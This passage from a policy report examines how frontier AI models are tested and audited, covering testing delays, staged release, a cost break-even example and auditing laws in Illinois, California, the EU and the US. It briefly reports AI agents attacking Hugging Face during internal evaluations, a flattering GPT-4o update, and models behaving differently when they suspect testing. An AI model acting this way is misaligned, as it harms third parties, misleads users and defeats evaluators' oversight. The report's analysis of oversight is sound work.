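Less than a week is enough time to run automated question sets, but not to study whether the model helps people do something dangerous. The longest periods in the table are for evaluators embedded in a company, and their work does not have to finish before a particular model comes out. They can learn how the company works and prepare their tests between releases, so they need less time when a new model is ready.

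AI evaluators also face queues, even though there are far fewer frontier models than toys. New models often come out together, as three did on 22 September 2026, and an institute with one team of biologists cannot test three models for biological risks at once. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, also told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, so a shortage in one speciality could delay the whole audit.

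*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to work out who should audit AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could do more of the routine work, and governments would need them if there were many audits. Even with their help, a big jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

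Their division of work would put scarce government specialists where secrecy and independence matter most. But they looked at who does the auditing in each industry and didn't measure how well the auditing works. They cite aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved, yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

### Before, during and after release

A developer can also shorten the delay by releasing a model in stages, or avoid it by testing the model while people are using it.

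| Approach | Delay | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The whole test, plus any queue | Harm to the public from faults that the test finds | The evaluator has not seen how people will really use the model |
| Staged release | Short for the first users, longer for everyone else | Widespread harm, if the early stages reveal the fault | The first users may cause harm or suffer it |
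| Continuous testing | None | Further harm from faults found after release | Someone may already have been hurt |

Staged release works best when the first users can reduce the danger. Companies that get early access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview can use its hacking skill to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have it. Delaying release to everybody for a long time would delay these fixes too. Staged release is less useful if the first users are very different from later ones. For example, a bank's security team is unlikely to find out whether a model gives bad advice to lonely teenagers.

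Continuous testing depends on the developer being able to withdraw or repair the model. OpenAI could start withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies, so it has much more reason to finish testing before release.

Continuous testing can include checking samples of ordinary use, when the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Chiodo argues for this, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both seem to be right, so evaluators need these samples as well as tests designed to reveal problems in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining constant automated checks of the model's behaviour, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and occasional deep reviews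 of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. Most of this work would not delay a release.

None of these approaches removes the risks from a developer's internal use. During OpenAI's own evaluations, its agents attacked Hugging Face, so delaying a public release would not have stopped them. A delay may even give the developer longer to use a powerful model privately, for instance to speed up its research, while outsiders know little about it. To reduce that risk, evaluators would have to test the model before employees use it widely or give it access to important systems.

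### A break-even example

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how likely the model is to have a serious fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would bring its users and developer $50 million in benefits each week, so a four-week test costs $200 million in lost benefits. A serious fault would cause $10 billion in harm. If the model has one, the test has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and the developer can then fix it without further delay.

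If p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, the test prevents an average of p × 0.5 × $10 billion in harm. This equals the $200 million cost when p is 4 percent. Above that, the test is worth the delay. The answer changes with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Chance of a serious fault at which testing breaks even |
|---|---|
| Four-week test before release | 4% |
| The same test after eight weeks in a queue | 12% |
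| Staged release during the test, with half the benefits available and a tenth of the harm occurring before the test ends | 2.2% |
| Test before release, but $4 billion of the harm comes from internal use before the test ends | 6.7% |

The queue triples the break-even chance because it triples the cost without improving the test. Staged release does better than holding the model back completely if the chance of a serious fault is below 20 percent. Above that, the harm done during the early stages outweighs the benefits of starting earlier.

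The developer's own calculation may be very different. Suppose it receives $30 million of the weekly benefits and would have to pay for only $1 billion of the harm. The test would cost the developer $120 million, so the delay would be worthwhile for it only if the chance of a serious fault were above 24 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, the developer would be better off financially if it skipped the test, even though the test is well worth its total cost to society.

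Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and the size of the possible harm is the most disputed. If a serious fault could cause $1 trillion in harm instead of $10 billion, the original four-week test would break even at a chance of 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. Two people could therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects AI accidents to resemble ordinary software failures and the other expects a catastrophe.

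## Laws and proposals for approving AI testers

Developers can gain by skipping a worthwhile test, so a law may have to require it. Someone must then decide who is competent to do the test, who pays, and what happens after a bad result. Laws and proposals from 2024 to 2026 differ on these points. Most use the term "audit", which can mean testing a model, checking a company's security, or reviewing whether managers follow their own safety policy.

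### Three steps for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues divide each audit into three stages: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A different organisation can do each stage. For a hacking test, a government institute could write the tasks, a private evaluator could run them, and the institute could then decide whether the result was worrying.

One proposal is to choose the auditor in three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, which depends on how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to check the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If the audit is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. The developer may choose the auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure. The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills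 and access, or could build them most efficiently. Private firms are better suited when there are many audits and little secret information. The third step is to pick an auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, the steps give governments a direct role in critical tests, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. Private auditors could run standard question sets, and could also audit governance and security because they already do similar work in other industries. The government would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work.

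The method is less exact than it looks. The researchers scored nine regimes from 1 to 3 on seven factors, using rough stand-ins such as the number of Google News results for public concern. Radio devices averaged 1.43, financial products 1.5, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. Depending on the assumptions, advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7, just above financial products, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and someone who fears a catastrophe could therefore use the method to reach opposite conclusions.

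Their staffing estimates have the same problem. They scaled each regulator's audit staff to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. By this method, an AI regulator would need 600 to 900 people if modelled on aviation regulation and fewer than 30 if modelled on radio device regulation. The researchers call these figures rough approximations.

The paper did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, so its claim that a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions is an assumption. It shows that governments tend to do more of the auditing in riskier industries, but not that this makes those industries safer.

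Governments may be unable to hire enough specialists, but Stein and colleagues reply that a public body might manage the number of audits because there are few frontier developers. For busy periods, it could also keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance. Those experts would need strict conflict-of-interest rules, since many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or hope to.

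### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, who want private organisations to do most of the auditing, focus on how much a reader can trust an audit's result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The levels don't measure how safe a model is, so an audit at the highest level could show that a model is dangerous.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out any company deception that would materially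 change their conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the filters on the version the developer supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor might also check internal records to see whether employees use the model without filters. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out that the developer had supplied a specially prepared version, the AI equivalent of a golden sample. On this scale, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic seem closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR interviewed staff and examined internal data.

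The levels could stop companies from calling both a two-day test and a four-month investigation an "independent audit". But they could also encourage box-ticking if auditors only worked through a list of requirements for each level. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They propose that auditors be allowed to choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, and that someone check the auditors.

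### The PCAOB as a model

For that job, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, sets standards for them, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. The AI version would write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

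PCAOB inspectors judged that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. Still, the failure rate is high for a profession that had been under inspection for two decades.

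Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux looked at foreign companies listed in the United States and compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whose governments did not allow it. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

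Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at the firm. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered their work on those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI auditor that knew which of its evaluations a checker planned to repeat could alter its work in the same way, so the checker would have to keep its choices secret.

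The PCAOB's funding is better protected than CAISI's. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, about 36 times CAISI's regular $10 million (SEC, 2026). Most of the money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so no company can stop paying because it dislikes an inspection. But the SEC, which supervises the board, approves the budget each year, and it cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent.

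The main weakness of this model is that companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor can lose a client by reporting honestly. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and want standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as well as urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes addressing the payment problem with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The pooled fees and assigned auditors resemble those of the Gujarat reform, which also included back-checks.

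Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the memo with Nicholas Garcia, compares the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind one of the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" so that developers will let them back in.

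A pool would make auditors less dependent on a few large clients, but not completely independent of them. An auditor with two clients that pay equal fees loses half its income if one leaves. If five developers pay equally into a pool and one leaves, the pool loses a fifth of its income, and the auditors share the loss. The threat of leaving is much weaker with a pool, but a developer could still make it because the memo proposes voluntary fees. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would remove that threat.

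Assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. If only two organisations can test for scheming, the clearinghouse has little choice, and a developer can easily guess which one it will get.

The memo recommends that private auditors do the testing, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a president who can pressure an agency might also influence whom the memo's proposed federal clearinghouse accredits. Having several private auditors would help, because an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to deal with people outside the government. Siegel Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

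### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, enacted in 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm's summary that quotes the statute, describes an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the safety policies that developers must publish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds an assessment of the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader examination of "model risks and mitigations", but the statutory wording quoted in DLA Piper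 (2026) supports the narrower reading.

On that reading, if a developer's policy promises a hacking test before each release, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. The auditor does not have to repeat the test or ask whether the policy's threshold was sensible. A developer with a weak policy could therefore pass more easily than one that sometimes broke a demanding policy.

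The auditor has a stronger right of access than evaluators get under voluntary contracts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for its access to Anthropic.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor and the developer it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, apart from the fee. Goodfire therefore could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic held a stake in it, and Scale AI could not audit Meta. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, notes that the fee also cannot depend on the result. A developer can still drop an auditor the next year over an unfavourable report.

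The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce them. The publicity may matter more than the fine to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

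Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan disagrees, arguing that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, since a law can make a reluctant company accept an audit, but its staff may then answer only the auditor's questions. Requiring auditors to publish what they could not examine would make this easier to notice.

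Neither New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, nor California's law on frontier developers requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers in those states can describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire one every year.

### California regulates the auditors

California has instead started with rules for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, for instance after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

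The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a designated auditor take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It does not require developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the published standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case, so the injured person could still respond to a good audit by pointing to what it did not cover.

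Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given audits much more legal weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that granted civil immunity for harm from models that a private organisation had certified. Another version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise.

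The legislature was probably right to drop these rules. Protection from lawsuits could be worth billions to a developer, so developers would have had a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier. But without that protection or a duty to be audited, they have little reason to use the scheme unless their customers, insurers or another state ask for it.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An ordinary test of a model's hacking skill probably falls outside this definition, so METR, Apollo and Irregular may not need to register for much of the work they do now.

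CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the full rules. Auditors cannot assess their own work and must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. They must also report any gaps in the access they received, which partly addresses the worry about minimal cooperation, though the law requires them to tell only the company. An auditing firm cannot assign an audit to anyone who worked on the same subject for that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

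Registration does not prove competence. The auditor describes its own services and methods, and the state publishes the description with a warning that this is not an endorsement. When AB 1405 was still a bill, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it was premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that it was a good first step. The timetable partly addresses the objection, because the criteria under SB 813 are due a year before the register opens, but an auditor can register under AB 1405 without meeting them.

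### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU has the closest equivalent to product certification. Its AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before such a system goes on the market. Article 43 of the Act lets providers of systems that approve loans or decide who receives benefits do this assessment themselves, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as external.

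Under the Act, notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, and AI built into products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices. A provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can check its own biometric system. Otherwise, it has to use a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

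For biometric systems, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland, but the notified body can examine the data used to train and test the system. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. If other methods have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, which amounts to white-box access. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and it must audit the provider periodically. The Act does not require those audits to be unannounced, so providers could be warned of them in advance, as PIP was.

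The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies and notified bodies more time to prepare, but it leaves the public without the checks for longer.

None of this covers general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which the Commission can evaluate itself. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should use qualified outside evaluators and give them free access, unless they have searched early and found nobody suitable. The exception is reasonable given a shortage of evaluators, but it could also reward developers for not searching hard.

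### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is much less demanding. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Signing was voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. CNBC notes that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and who they would report to.

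Trump argues that the industry should police itself because regulation could slow a business that is driving the economy. A voluntary accord can also start immediately, whereas Illinois developers have until 2028 to comply. But a company could satisfy the clause by hiring a friendly evaluator for a few days.

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, but not a developer's employees who talk to the auditor.

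### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who accredits and checks the tester | Access | Deadline and result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Public body for critical tests, a supervised market for others | Public budget and industry fees | Public body | Grey-box or white-box for critical tests | No deadline, and consequences left for later work |
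| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, under standard terms | Developer, until someone finds a better method | Accreditation programme and "auditor of auditors" | Depends on the assurance level | Findings lapse when conditions change |
| Federation of American Scientists | Clearinghouse | Developers, through the clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, under government oversight | Depends on developers taking part | Testing before release |
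| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State agency designates some auditors and registers others | No general right | Criteria by 2028, register by 2029; a bad audit does not block a model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No accreditor; the attorney general enforces the Act | Everything reasonably necessary | Yearly from 2028; fines for violations |
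| New York, RAISE Act | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Nobody | No auditor's right | No audit deadline |
| EU notified bodies | Provider, except for police and immigration uses | Provider | National authorities | Data, and the model if necessary | From December 2027; no certificate, no sale |
| White House accord | Developer | Unsettled | Nobody | Unsettled | No deadline or penalty |

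Every law in the table lets the developer or provider choose the tester, apart from the EU's exception for police and immigration authorities. The clearinghouse is the only design that takes this choice away for every audit of a participating developer. Only the EU's rule makes a product's sale depend on an outside tester's approval, and it does not apply to frontier models as such.

### Will there be enough auditors?

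All these arrangements need qualified people. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and say that auditors should also study the incentives inside companies. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, had already found a substantial gap between the demand for such experts and the supply.

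The dates could make the shortage worse. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for judging auditors are due and a year before its register has to open. The first Illinois audits may therefore go to large accounting firms, which have staff and compliance experience but know less about frontier models. AB 1405 makes it easier for accountants to do audits in California by treating those who are licensed and follow their profession's rules as meeting its independence and competence requirements.

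Money would attract more auditors, but it has to come from outside the company being tested. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund managed independently of the developers. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules, such as having a record of finding faults in models and good internal security. The fund could start before Congress agreed on a clearinghouse. It could also pay for training, which would help little with audits in 2028 but might help a few years later.

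More rules may follow. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. In Congress, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. A federal law could spare auditors from learning different rules for each state, but if it required audits everywhere at once, developers would compete for the same few specialists.
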